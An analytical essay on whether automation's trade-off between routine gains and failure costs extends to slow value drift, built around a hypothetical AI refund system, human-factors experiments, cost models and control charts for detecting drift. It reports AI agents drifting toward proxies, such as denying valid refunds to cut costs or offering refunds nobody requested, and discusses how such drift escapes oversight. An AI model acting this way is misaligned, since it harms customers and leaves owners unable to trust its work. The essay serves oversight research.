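# Does the trade-off between routine gains and failure costs in automation hold for slow value drift?

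## The trade-off and the kind of failure in question

Human factors research, the study of how people and machines work together, has long described a trade-off in automation. When a machine takes over more of a task, the task goes better in routine conditions, but people cope worse when the machine fails. Most of the evidence concerns failures that are sudden and easy to see. An AI system that runs part of an organization's work can also fail slowly, continuing to work competently while its results drift away from what the organization wanted.

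Customer refunds are a convenient example because companies already use AI to handle them. Air India uses Agentforce, a platform from the software company Salesforce for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). According to Salesforce's September 2026 announcement, published in The Tribune as *Air India Accelerates Customer Service Transformation with Salesforce Agentforce*, the software handles the validation, approval and back-end processing of refunds, and has cut the airline's internal processing time from about 14 days to about four hours. The airline judges such projects on revenue, cost, customer experience and new capabilities, according to Business Standard's *Air India expands Salesforce's AI use to streamline customer services*.

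An imaginary retailer has a similar system, which its managers score on cost per case. One morning in March the system stops. Claims pile up, customers call, and by noon a supervisor has assigned six people to process the claims.

Alternatively, the system never stops running. Every month the retailer tunes it on past results and keeps the version with the lowest cost per case. Over a year, the system gradually comes to refuse claims it should pay under the retailer's own policy. It still sends courteous replies within hours, and the monthly cost report looks better than it did a year ago.

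### The lumberjack effect

The trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a higher degree of automation improves the joint performance of person and machine and reduces the person's workload while the automation works as intended, but makes matters worse when it fails or makes errors. In their example, a surgeon using a more automated navigation system should be faster and more accurate when the system is right, but the surgeon's performance should suffer more when it is wrong. The claim rests mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies.

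*Degree of automation* means how much of the task the machine does. The usual way of ranking it is based on *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Its purpose was to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The scheme divides a task into four stages. For a refund, the machine might gather information (the order, the payment record and the customer's message), analyse it (to check whether the claim falls within the policy), choose an action (pay, refuse, or pass the claim to a person) and carry it out (send the money and the letter).

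Within each stage, the machine can do more or less. At the choosing stage, it might offer a clerk several options, pick one that goes ahead unless the clerk objects, or decide alone. Later stages and fuller control within a stage both count as more automation. This gives only a ranking, so we can say that a system that decides alone is more automated than one that only sorts the claims, but not by how much.

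*Routine performance* is how well person and machine do the task together while the automation works as intended. At the retailer, it would cover how fast claims are settled and whether valid claims are paid and invalid ones are not. *Failure performance* is how well the task is done after the automation fails, and researchers usually measure it once a person has taken the task back. For the March morning, it would be the speed and accuracy of the six people on the queue, some of whom may not have settled a claim by hand for two years.

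*Situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of the current state of the process and of the automation, is supposed to link the two. It is narrower than expertise. Wickens and colleagues point out that a control-room operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Likewise, a refund supervisor can know that the refusal rate matters without knowing what it was last month. According to the lumberjack account, people whose machine does more of the work know less about the current state, which is partly why they cope badly when the machine fails.

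Wickens and colleagues' account of failure covers more than the sudden loss of a system. For a system that guides nuclear operators through procedures, they would also count a wrong step that it suggests or a critical plant state that it fails to report. In all of these cases, the machine does its assigned job badly. After its year of tuning, the retailer's system is better than ever at the job managers score it on, so it isn't obvious that a claim about failures applies to it.

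### Four conditions that look alike from outside

When a company refuses a valid claim, the customer cannot tell which of several different internal causes led to the refusal, and often the company cannot either.

A *discrete breakdown* has a clear start, after which the automation visibly stops doing its task. In the March morning example, the system temporarily loses all its competence, but its aim is unchanged, and it settles claims as before once engineers restart it.

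A *silent reliability loss* is an unannounced rise in the error rate while the goal stays the same. Suppose a supplier changes the layout of its receipts and the system starts to misread the amounts, so some customers get too much and others too little. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a check for such errors in customer-service agents, such as refunds larger than the customer's payment, credits of the wrong value and incorrect charges. Unlike in a breakdown, no one has been told, and the system still settles most claims correctly.

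The other two conditions concern the aim. A machine's aim here means the outcome that its decisions in effect serve, which an observer can infer from the pattern of decisions without assuming that the software wants anything. Owners can seldom measure what they want directly, so they measure a *proxy*, or stand-in. For example, they may measure cost per case in place of the sound handling of claims, or the cost of care in place of medical need. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) describes, using second-hand figures, retail support systems that improve on the proxy, shorter handling time, while repeat contacts and abandoned purchases increase.

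A *fixed gap* is a constant difference between the proxy that a function pursues and the owners' intent. For example, the retailer's system might refuse every claim without a photograph from its first day, because those claims cost the most to check. If 20 of them a week are valid, 1,000 customers will have lost money after 50 weeks. The system will be as competent as it was at the start, and its aim will still be slightly wrong in the same way.

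*Value drift* is a growing gap between what a function in effect pursues and what its owners intend, while the function still works competently. The retailer's system might follow policy at the start of the year. By June it might refuse customers who have returned several things before, and by December it might refuse most claims under 30 dollars, since few of those customers write back. This fourth condition is the only one in which the gap between the function's aim and the owners' intent changes.

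A refund system can drift toward refusing refunds or toward giving them too freely, depending on what its owners reward. Researchers have described similar cases of both in AI agents. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents misled by their stored memories, includes an agent that reads forum posts about customers who exploit return policies and generalizes from them to rigid rules for declining claims. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a service agent that learns from its own records that refunds go together with good feedback, and begins to offer refunds to people who have not asked for one.

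The nearest established term is goal drift, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) defines as an agent's tendency to stray progressively from the objective it was first given. An agent can drift through action or, more often, through inaction, as when it is newly instructed to hold only climate-friendly shares but doesn't sell the old ones. Researchers measure goal drift by comparing the agent's plans and actions with the original specification. Value drift is broader, because the specification itself can be wrong. If the retailer's specification reads "minimize cost per case", a system that refuses a growing number of valid claims is still following it fully. The gap between what the system does and what its owners want can also widen when the owners change their minds and leave the system as it was, for example if the retailer decides to win customers with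 generous refunds.

Drift is measured against the owners' intent, so harm to customers does not by itself show drift. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports that some businesses count on consumers giving up on refunds. If such a business uses a system that wears claimants down, the system is doing what its owner wants, and people who reasonably object to it are objecting to the owner.

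Reliability loss and value drift are the hardest pair to tell apart in practice. The direction of the errors offers a clue. Misread receipts should produce overpayments as well as refusals and leave the cost per case roughly unchanged, whereas drift toward a cheap proxy produces errors that mostly save money. This clue can mislead, because a receipt reader that fails only on high amounts might also produce only refusals. The remedy settles which problem it is. Repairing the receipt reader ends reliability loss but does nothing for value drift, which requires the retailer to change what it rewards.

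### Two questions about slow departures

Does the cost of failure still rise with the degree of automation when the departure is slow? For a breakdown, failure performance is a reasonable measure of that cost. In a case of drift, no one takes the task back, at least for a long while, so there is no failure performance to measure. The cost is the harm that builds up during the *detection delay* (the time from the start of the fault or departure until someone with authority to act recognises it), plus whatever is then needed to put things right. How these parts add up is a theoretical question, but the reasons for expecting either answer are easy to state.

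On one side, a clerk who chooses the action for each claim has to read the claim, so if the system's analysis grows harsher from month to month, she sees the evidence several dozen times a day. If the system also chooses the action and makes the payment, nobody reads the claims. More automation would then mean a longer delay before anyone notices the drift, and more customers affected per week of delay.

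However, the clerk works for the same managers and very likely answers to the same cost target. She may approve whatever the system suggests, or gradually come to regard its harsher standard as normal. In either case, a lower degree of automation gives the retailer slower refunds and no earlier warning. A fully automated system may even have an advantage if it keeps a complete record of its decisions that an auditor can search, which clerks do not. So the lumberjack pattern could hold for slow departures, disappear, or in some organizations reverse.

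The second question is whether *recovery* is a different task when nothing has visibly failed. Recovery covers everything from recognizing a fault or departure to restoring the intended function, including repairing the harm done. After the breakdown in March, the staff know what happened and roughly when. They need enough skill to settle claims by hand, enough people to keep up with the queue, and an engineer.

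After a year of drift, someone has to notice in the first place, and the usual alarms may be silent. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, told CBS News that she used to let some returns drop because of the annoyance; an AI agent has since got 250 dollars back for her. A wrongly refused customer who gives up in this way lowers the retailer's cost per case and generates no complaint. (If many customers send agents of their own to argue, some of that missing signal may come back.)

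If somebody does notice the departure, the retailer must find out when it began, which versions of the system it affected and which refusals were wrong. Identifying the wrong refusals requires people who can still judge a claim on its merits. The retailer must also agree on what the policy was meant to achieve, which finance and customer service may never have agreed on. It has to do all this while the system is still running fast and doing well by the official measure, and someone must be willing to switch it off or rework it anyway. This work is unlike taking over the controls, although both may depend on skills that long automation wears away.

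### What each kind of evidence could show

A direct test would involve running the same function at several levels of automation, letting its aim shift slowly and without notice, and tracking the harm and the repair for months. A study that does less than this can answer only part of the two questions.

In classic experiments, researchers assign people to different degrees of automation and then make the automation fail, so they can show that the degree of automation causes the difference in performance. These experiments can establish the pattern for failures with a clear start, which provides a baseline for comparing slow ones. But the results may not hold outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of the models behind the effect, agree with a fellow researcher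 that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A refund department with targets and a budget is even less like the laboratory than a control room is. Theory can help extend the results by showing under which assumptions a small, lasting loss overtakes a large, brief one, but it can't show which of those assumptions hold at a given company.

Experiments on slow and silent faults come closer to answering the first question, because they can measure how detection delay varies with the size of a fault, its speed and the amount of automation around it. But in most of these faults, the machine gets worse at an unchanged goal. A person who notices when a machine misreads receipts might not notice when it reads them correctly and applies the wrong standard. The experiments can only make it more or less plausible that they would.

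Tests of AI agents on long tasks, by contrast, let a researcher specify the intended goal, apply pressure toward a proxy, and see whether the agent's aim shifts while it remains competent. They can show that value drift happens in such systems, how fast, and under what conditions. If no human overseer takes part, the test provides little evidence about whether more automation delays detection, and none about how an organization recovers.

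The best evidence on recovery will probably come from case reports of automated functions that ran wrong for months or years, since these can record who noticed, what the signal was, and how long the repair took. But case reports exist only for failures that someone discovered, and they rarely compare two degrees of automation. Records of AI systems in ordinary use can supply some of what is missing, especially how much people delegate and how often they check or interrupt. These records contain only what somebody chose to log, though. Turnaround time for refunds is easy to log, but measuring the share of refusals that were wrong would require someone to decide each of those claims again.

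Re-deciding a sample of claims is one form of oversight that can be done before a failure occurs. Trials of such methods are relevant to both questions. If regular audits or planted test cases shorten the detection delay at every degree of automation, the harm from drift may depend more on the checking than on the degree of automation. If the people who run the checks find the drift but cannot get anyone to act on it, practice at manual work would not improve that part of recovery.

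## The experiments behind the trade-off

In a typical experiment on the lumberjack effect, a volunteer supervises a simulated process with an automated aid. The aid works well for a while, and then the experimenter makes it fail. Each of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis compared at least two degrees of automation. Whether the effect extends to a refund system that slowly goes wrong depends partly on what failed in those experiments and how the volunteers found out.

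### How the meta-analysis worked

The 18 experiments came from several fields, including aviation and process control, and used different measures, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people performed. Two conditions tied on performance unless the original paper had reported a statistically significant difference between them.

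To compare the two orders, the researchers used Kendall's tau, a correlation for rankings. Tau is based on whether the more automated condition in each pair also has the better performance. It is +1 if the more automated condition is better in every pair, −1 if it is worse in every pair, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do significantly worse with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. Two of the three pairs are reversals, and the third is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −.82.

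The researchers averaged the taus across experiments, with these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better in 12, no difference in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.34 | Worse in 5, no clear difference in 3, better in 1 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +.29 | Better in 3, no difference in 5 |
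| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | Lower in 6, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Lower in 5, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |

The evidence is strongest for the routine benefit (p < .001). It is weaker but still significant for the loss after a return to manual work (p = .03), and borderline for workload and situation awareness. Eight of the nine experiments that measured both kinds of performance also fit the trade-off, with a higher tau for routine work than for manual work after a failure. In the ninth, tau was zero for both.

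Because the method uses only ranks, a tau of −.34 measures how consistently people did worse, but not how much worse. Automation is worth its risks to an owner only if the gain on ordinary days outweighs the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability, and the meta-analysis can't supply either figure.

"Failure" also has a narrow meaning in the second row of the table, which includes a result only if the automation broke down completely after a period of reliable work and the person had to resume the same task by hand. This definition covers the retailer's March morning but not its year of drift.

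The researchers did count some cases in which the aid was wrong but kept running. When people followed bad advice, or missed a problem because the aid had not reported it, the researchers treated the error as a sign of lost situation awareness. The average of −.29 therefore combines these errors with results from questionnaires and tests of what people knew.

That average leaves out two of the most relevant findings about wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes both. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended a response.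 Many of the errors occurred when pilots followed the recommendation even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it didn't fit. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in military command decisions. The meta-analysis has no entry for situation awareness or failure performance for either experiment. The evidence that more automation makes wrong advice more harmful is therefore somewhat stronger than the averages suggest, although it comes from advice that was wrong from the moment it appeared.

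Some direct evidence on the mechanism also comes from *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*. When the automation was unreliable, people whose automation did more than gather information took longer to notice an approaching collision. Their poorer knowledge of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations accounted for the delay.

### The step from analysing to choosing

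In the meta-analysis, the researchers also found one circumstance that made the trade-off stronger. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. Across these six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for the return to manual work. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep the current situation in mind, which makes it easier for them to take over. They advise designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

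The −.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments have an entry for the return to manual work, with taus of −.82 and −1. The same three Berlin researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. In the other seven experiments that measured the return to manual work, the average tau is only about −.17.

One of the Berlin experiments compared only two aids, so a single significant difference is enough to produce a tau of −1. In the other, the first experiment in Manzey and colleagues' paper, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system's valves could leak or jam, and its sensors could fail. Some students had to find and manage the faults unaided. The others had one of three aids, which either diagnosed the fault, also listed the right actions, or carried out those actions once the student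 had confirmed them.

All the aids improved performance and reduced workload. After the aid broke down completely, however, only the students who had used the most automated version had trouble working by hand. The meta-analysis places the loss at the point where automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions, but here it appeared one step later. Students whose aid recommended actions but left them to carry those actions out did not show the loss.

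In the same experiment, students tended to accept the aid's diagnosis without checking it fully, regardless of how much else the aid did. An unnoticed wrong diagnosis therefore did about the same harm at every degree of automation, whereas a complete breakdown did more harm at the highest degree. If slow drift is more like wrong advice than a breakdown, a lower degree of automation might offer less protection than the lumberjack effect implies.

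An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with a similar task suggests the opposite. According to Manzey and colleagues, people whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it did better after a breakdown than people whose aid only recommended actions. The veto group had apparently spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results, so it's hard to know what caused the difference.

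The line between analysing and choosing also matters to value drift because a diagnosis is right or wrong as a matter of fact, while a choice also depends on how somebody weighs the consequences. A physician and a decision aid may reach the same diagnosis but different conclusions about surgery, because the physician gives more weight to the danger of an unnecessary operation. The retailer's system likewise weighs consequences differently from its owners when it refuses a valid claim to save money. In the icing, command and life-support tasks, the experimenters had fixed the right answer in advance, so the aids could misjudge the facts but could not weigh the consequences differently from the people using them.

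### A nuclear control room without the trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four used military personnel working outside their own field. Only one of the four, which used air traffic controllers, measured the return to manual work, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect.

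The pair then published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, supported by a computerized procedure system. Each crew worked at all four degrees of automation, which started with manual work. In every scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open during the test. The right response was to close the block valve coupled to it. A later disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the stuck valve matter again.

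According to the lumberjack model, crews with more automation should have handled the valve worse. The researchers found no effect of the degree of automation on performance or workload. Situation awareness, as they measured it, rose with the degree of automation. They concluded that designers of complex systems had little to gain from the model.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed and the procedure system had not. A more automated aid that still works might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not what the readings were at the time. Finally, they thought the study gave too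 little weight to the operators' reports of feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

The objection about the valve is good, but the distinction it draws is not entirely clean. The procedure system could not continue with the valve stuck open, because the conditions for the next step were not met. To the crew, the automation was no longer useful, even though nothing was wrong with it. Another critic of the study, who shared most of the other objections, accepted that many real automation failures are of this sort. But she worried that after the first stuck valve, the crews could hardly have been surprised by the next.

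Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and they calculated that this analysis had high statistical power. That makes it less likely that the small sample hid a large effect. But their earlier paper lends some support to the main objection. Its table of results lists what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance, with no entry for it under the return to manual work.

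So the study gives a reason to doubt that more automation always leaves experienced crews less able to deal with trouble in the plant. It does not show how such crews would do if the procedure system suggested a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues are right about that gap, but they had no data from a complex workplace to fill it, and they describe the question as open. The experiment is also limited as evidence about slow drift. The crews knew that the valve ought to close, and the procedure system was directing them toward the same result, so nobody had to discover that the automation was serving the wrong purpose.

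### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson later argued that the field's idea of automation failure was itself too narrow. In their view, experimenters rely far too much on sudden and unexplained losses of function, whereas accidents in aviation and industry have more tangled origins. They proposed a taxonomy to help researchers design more realistic failures. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, summarise its categories:

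- *Elementary failures* affect an isolated part of the automation, for example when it loses power.
- *Systemic failures* arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions. An autopilot may compensate for a failing component, for instance, and so hide the problem from the crew.
- *Breakdowns in human-automation interaction* include hidden changes of mode and automation whose goals the operator cannot see.
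- *Human and organizational slips* form a separate group, which covers matters such as inadequate training.

Fifteen commentaries followed, one of which applied the taxonomy to 93 experiments on driving automation. The results partly supported the original complaint. Sudden loss of function was not the only failure used, since the car's automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode in 82 of the experiments. But only two experiments involved a systemic failure.

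The critic who had worried about the crews' lack of surprise also wrote one of the commentaries, objecting that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. For example, it lists accidentally switching off the automation as a human slip, although a badly designed control may have caused the slip. She also thought it put too much blame on operators. Her most important objection for this report was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different types of failure.

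In their reply, Skraaning and Jamieson said that they had meant to classify mechanisms for use in experiments, not to explain accidents. They pointed out that several of the human slips already include causes such as poor usability and bad training. They had no evidence that the types affect people differently, but said they were running simulator experiments on systemic failures to find out. Until such evidence exists, neither side can say much about unfamiliar kinds of failure. Results from breakdowns would be a fair guide to the other types if people respond to all of them in much the same way. Otherwise, each type, including slow drift, needs its own experiments.

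The taxonomy covers, at most partly, systems that work as built but toward the wrong end. Its systemic failures include automation that works as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a closer match, which they call design-induced failure, where the automation functions as programmed but works against the goals of its users or even its designers. Their example is a device on a Boeing 737 MAX that opens the cockpit door when cabin pressure fails. In a recent incident, the device worked, but the cockpit door swung into a lavatory door and blocked it.

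They attribute such failures to situations that designers did not foresee. That doesn't fit the retailer's refund system very well. The system handles ordinary, expected claims, and it goes wrong because of the score that managers chose. The door also has the same flaw every time it opens, whereas drift grows. Even if researchers classified the refund system as a design-induced failure, they could not use that category to represent a gap that is small in March and large by December.

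Whether automation has failed also depends on the standard chosen. Van Paassen and colleagues count automation as failing if it prevents operators from achieving their assigned goals. By that standard, a refund supervisor whose assigned goal is a low cost per case would have no failure to report as long as costs stayed low. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks who sets the expectation a system must meet, and whether the term "automation failure" is useful when every component meets its own standard but the whole falls short. Her example is hospital monitors that together produce so many alarms that staff tire of them and make mistakes.

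Chiou also worries that, after an accident, the term "automation failure" leads investigators to look at the technology and "human performance challenges" leads them to look at the operators. Neither term directs their attention to the organization. At the retailer, investigators who looked at the software or the staff would find that the software scored well and the staff met their targets, but they could overlook the managers who chose the score.

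Skraaning and Jamieson resisted calls to widen the definition to cover every bad outcome, because experimenters could then no longer agree on what they were testing. That is a sensible reason for a laboratory to keep the term narrow, but it means we can infer little about whether drift is rare or harmless from its absence from the taxonomy.

### Direct tests from 2025 and 2026

In the recent direct tests, which simulate air traffic control, the automation misses a conflict (two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, split 204 students equally between two kinds of automation. The lower-degree version highlighted all pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to decide which pairs would really conflict and move one of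 the aircraft. The higher-degree version moved the aircraft by itself.

Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, two in each half-hour session, while the screen still showed the automation as active. Students with the higher-degree version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, which supports the lumberjack effect, but both groups resolved about the same number of them. The researchers did not measure situation awareness or routine success at detecting conflicts, so they tested only the failure side of the trade-off.

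Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes about their workload, fatigue and trust. With either version, students were less likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when their workload was above their own average. Students in the lower-degree group also caught fewer of these conflicts when they were unusually tired, but those in the higher-degree group did not. The lower-degree group caught more of them when their trust rose, possibly because they had learned when to expect an error. The role of trust is unsettled, because an earlier experiment by the same team with the higher-degree version found that rising trust made people slower.

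These failures were harder to notice than a breakdown, because no message reported them and the automation kept handling other conflicts correctly. Still, a student could overlook a conflict for a few minutes at most. If nobody intervened, an alarm sounded when the two aircraft came too close, and both turned yellow on the map. The retailer has no equivalent alarm for a wrongly refused claim.

Testing the trade-off requires failures under at least two degrees of automation. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, a 2026 experiment that also used simulated air traffic, included failures under only one. Its participants worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with low automation and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. Because the low automation never malfunctioned, the experiment cannot show whether participants would have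 handled a failure more easily with it.

In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) report a result that goes against the simple prediction. They gave 192 people automation that highlighted possible conflicts, automation that resolved conflicts, or both. The automation failed only once. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting alone than with conflict resolution alone. The researchers suggest that people relied on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they missed a pair that wasn't highlighted.

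When people had both the highlighting and the higher-degree automation, and only the higher-degree automation failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the higher-degree automation alone, and slightly fewer missed it. When both failed together, the share who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than with the higher-degree automation alone.

The number of failures may explain why the two air traffic experiments differ. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment encountered six failures, so they had a chance to learn that a pair without a highlight might still be dangerous. Participants in Bowden and colleagues' experiment encountered only one, with no earlier failure to warn them. This explanation would fit Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, in which an aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more strongly than its successes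 did.

Slow drift gives people few obvious failures to learn from, which makes the single-failure experiment the more worrying comparison. The retailer might limit its risk by having the system only flag suspicious claims and leaving every decision to clerks. If the system gradually began to flag more valid claims from customers who had returned several things before, the clerks would still make every decision. But the flags might lead them to check those customers' claims most closely and approve the others with little scrutiny.

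## Theory of sudden and gradual losses

In experiments on the lumberjack effect, researchers measure how well people cope with a failure. An owner deciding how far to automate also needs to know what the failure will cost, which depends on how long it lasts. Simple arithmetic shows how a small weekly loss can eventually exceed a large, brief one. The figures for the imaginary retailer are illustrative.

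### What a departure costs

Suppose automation gains the retailer B dollars in an ordinary week. It breaks down with probability p in any given week, and each breakdown does D dollars of damage. The automation is worth B − pD dollars a week on average. If the lumberjack effect holds, B and D both rise with the degree of automation, and more automation pays only if B rises by more than pD.

Suppose a partly automated system gains $30,000 a week and breaks down about once in 100 weeks, at a cost of $500,000, so it is worth $25,000 a week on average. A fully automated system gains $40,000 a week and breaks down equally often, but each breakdown costs $2 million because hardly anyone can still settle claims by hand, so it is worth only $20,000. If both systems broke down half as often, the fully automated one would be worth more, at $30,000 a week compared with $27,500.

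Treating the damage from a breakdown as a lump sum is reasonable because breakdowns are usually short. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use and lost about $10 million a minute, a rate of loss that is hard to overlook. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and that the firm lost more than $460 million.

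A slow departure causes a weekly loss that continues until somebody ends it, rather than a lump-sum loss. At the retailer, the weekly loss is the value of the valid refunds that the system withholds against its owners' intent. If the gap is fixed and costs g dollars a week, the total loss after T weeks is gT. If the gap starts at zero and the weekly loss grows by r dollars each week, the weekly loss reaches rT at the end and averages half that, so the total is rT²/2.

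Doubling the time doubles the total cost of a fixed gap but quadruples the cost of steadily growing drift. For example, suppose a fixed gap costs $20,000 a week, while the weekly loss from drift grows by $1,000 each week. After 10 weeks, the fixed gap has cost $200,000 and the drift $50,000. After 40 weeks, each has cost $800,000. After 80 weeks, the fixed gap has cost $1.6 million and the drift $3.2 million. The formula assumes that drift widens the gap smoothly. If the gap widened in weekly steps, the drift would have cost $820,000 after 40 weeks.

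T includes the time it takes to detect the drift and the time it takes to correct the system. If managers discover the drift after 40 weeks and spend another eight arguing about what to do, those eight weeks add $352,000. The same delay in correcting the fixed gap would add $160,000.

Under the formula, the loss from drift rises with the degree of automation only if rT² rises. A more automated system may well drift faster, since no clerk is there to soften its decisions. But the loss is proportional to r and to the square of T, so automation's effect on the detection delay matters more than its effect on the speed of drift. If more automation doubled the speed of drift but halved the time before someone corrected it, the total loss would fall by half. This assumes that the gap widens steadily. Real drift could also level off, jump when a supplier updates the software, or reverse.

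### How long a small loss can go unnoticed

Manufacturers use control charts to tell when a process has changed. The retailer could use one too if its staff re-decided a random sample of claims each week and used the results to estimate how much money the system was wrongly withholding. Suppose chance variation gives these weekly estimates a standard deviation of $20,000.

The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, gives an alarm when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from its normal level. If nothing has changed, this happens about once in 370 readings, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software supplier SigmaXL. If the true level rises by three standard deviations, half of all readings exceed the limit, so the alarm comes after two readings on average. But if it rises by one standard deviation, each reading has only about a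 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit, and the alarm takes 44 readings on average.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations instead. Each week, the retailer would take the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds normal, subtract 0.5, and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The chart gives an alarm when the total passes 5. Readings of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4 would bring the total from 0 to 2, although none of them is remarkable on its own. A lasting rise of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 a week and triggers an alarm after 10.4 weeks on average.

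The table combines average waiting times from JMP, a statistics program, with the retailer's losses. The CUSUM figures are for a chart that tracks both increases and decreases, which requires two running totals.

| Lasting extra loss per week | Weeks to a Shewhart alarm | Total loss by then | Weeks to a CUSUM alarm | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (0.25 standard deviations) | 281 | $1,405,000 | 139 | $695,000 |
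| $10,000 (0.5) | 155 | $1,550,000 | 38 | $380,000 |
| $20,000 (1) | 44 | $880,000 | 10.4 | $208,000 |
| $60,000 (3) | 2 | $120,000 | 2.6 | $154,000 |

With either chart, the largest weekly loss does the least total damage because it ends so soon. The CUSUM chart detects small losses much faster than the other chart without giving more false alarms. When nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings, a figure also found in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

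The amount to subtract each week depends on the size of change that matters. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the shift the user most wants to detect, and warns that a chart set for small shifts reacts slowly to large ones. The retailer would therefore have to decide in advance how small a departure was worth catching.

These averages are for a loss that appears all at once and then stays the same. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts and trends as the main use of CUSUM charts, and a rough calculation shows how one would deal with drift. Suppose the weekly loss grows by $1,000 each week, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. Leaving out chance variation, the running total stays at zero for ten weeks, begins to climb, and passes 5 in week 24, when the drift has cost $288,000. If the drift is half as fast,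 the alarm comes in week 40, after a loss of $400,000. The slower drift costs more because it takes longer to become noticeable. (Chance variation would tend to bring both alarms forward.)

Even a CUSUM chart can fail in two common situations. In one, the retailer updates its baseline along with the drift, for example by comparing each week with the average of the previous 12 to allow for changing prices and seasons. Under steady drift, the current week is then always $6,500 above the baseline, or about a third of a standard deviation. Since the chart subtracts half a standard deviation every week, the total has no tendency to build up, however large the true loss becomes. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but gives false alarms whenever customers' behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the drift.

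In the other situation, the reading is the proxy itself. If the retailer charts cost per case, every wrongly refused claim improves the reading. A chart that gives alarms only for rising costs will miss the drift, and if the chart also gives alarms for falling costs, managers are likely to treat them as good news. Making the chart more sensitive doesn't help. The retailer needs a measurement that doesn't improve when the system drifts, such as its re-decided sample, which costs money to collect.

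### How automatic control hides a trend

Sometimes the automation itself conceals the change. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) points out that catastrophic breaks are relatively easy to identify. A gradual failure may be harder to see because automatic control compensates for it. If a leak in a tank slowly grows, for example, the controller keeps the level normal by opening the inlet valve a little further each day. The operator sees the level fall only once the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to manage.

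Bainbridge concludes that the automation should also monitor the variables for unusual movements. In the tank example, it would track the valve as well as the level. She rejects the idea that computers should imitate the gradual decline of human performance under strain. A gradual decline makes monitoring harder, so in her view "automatic systems should fail obviously".

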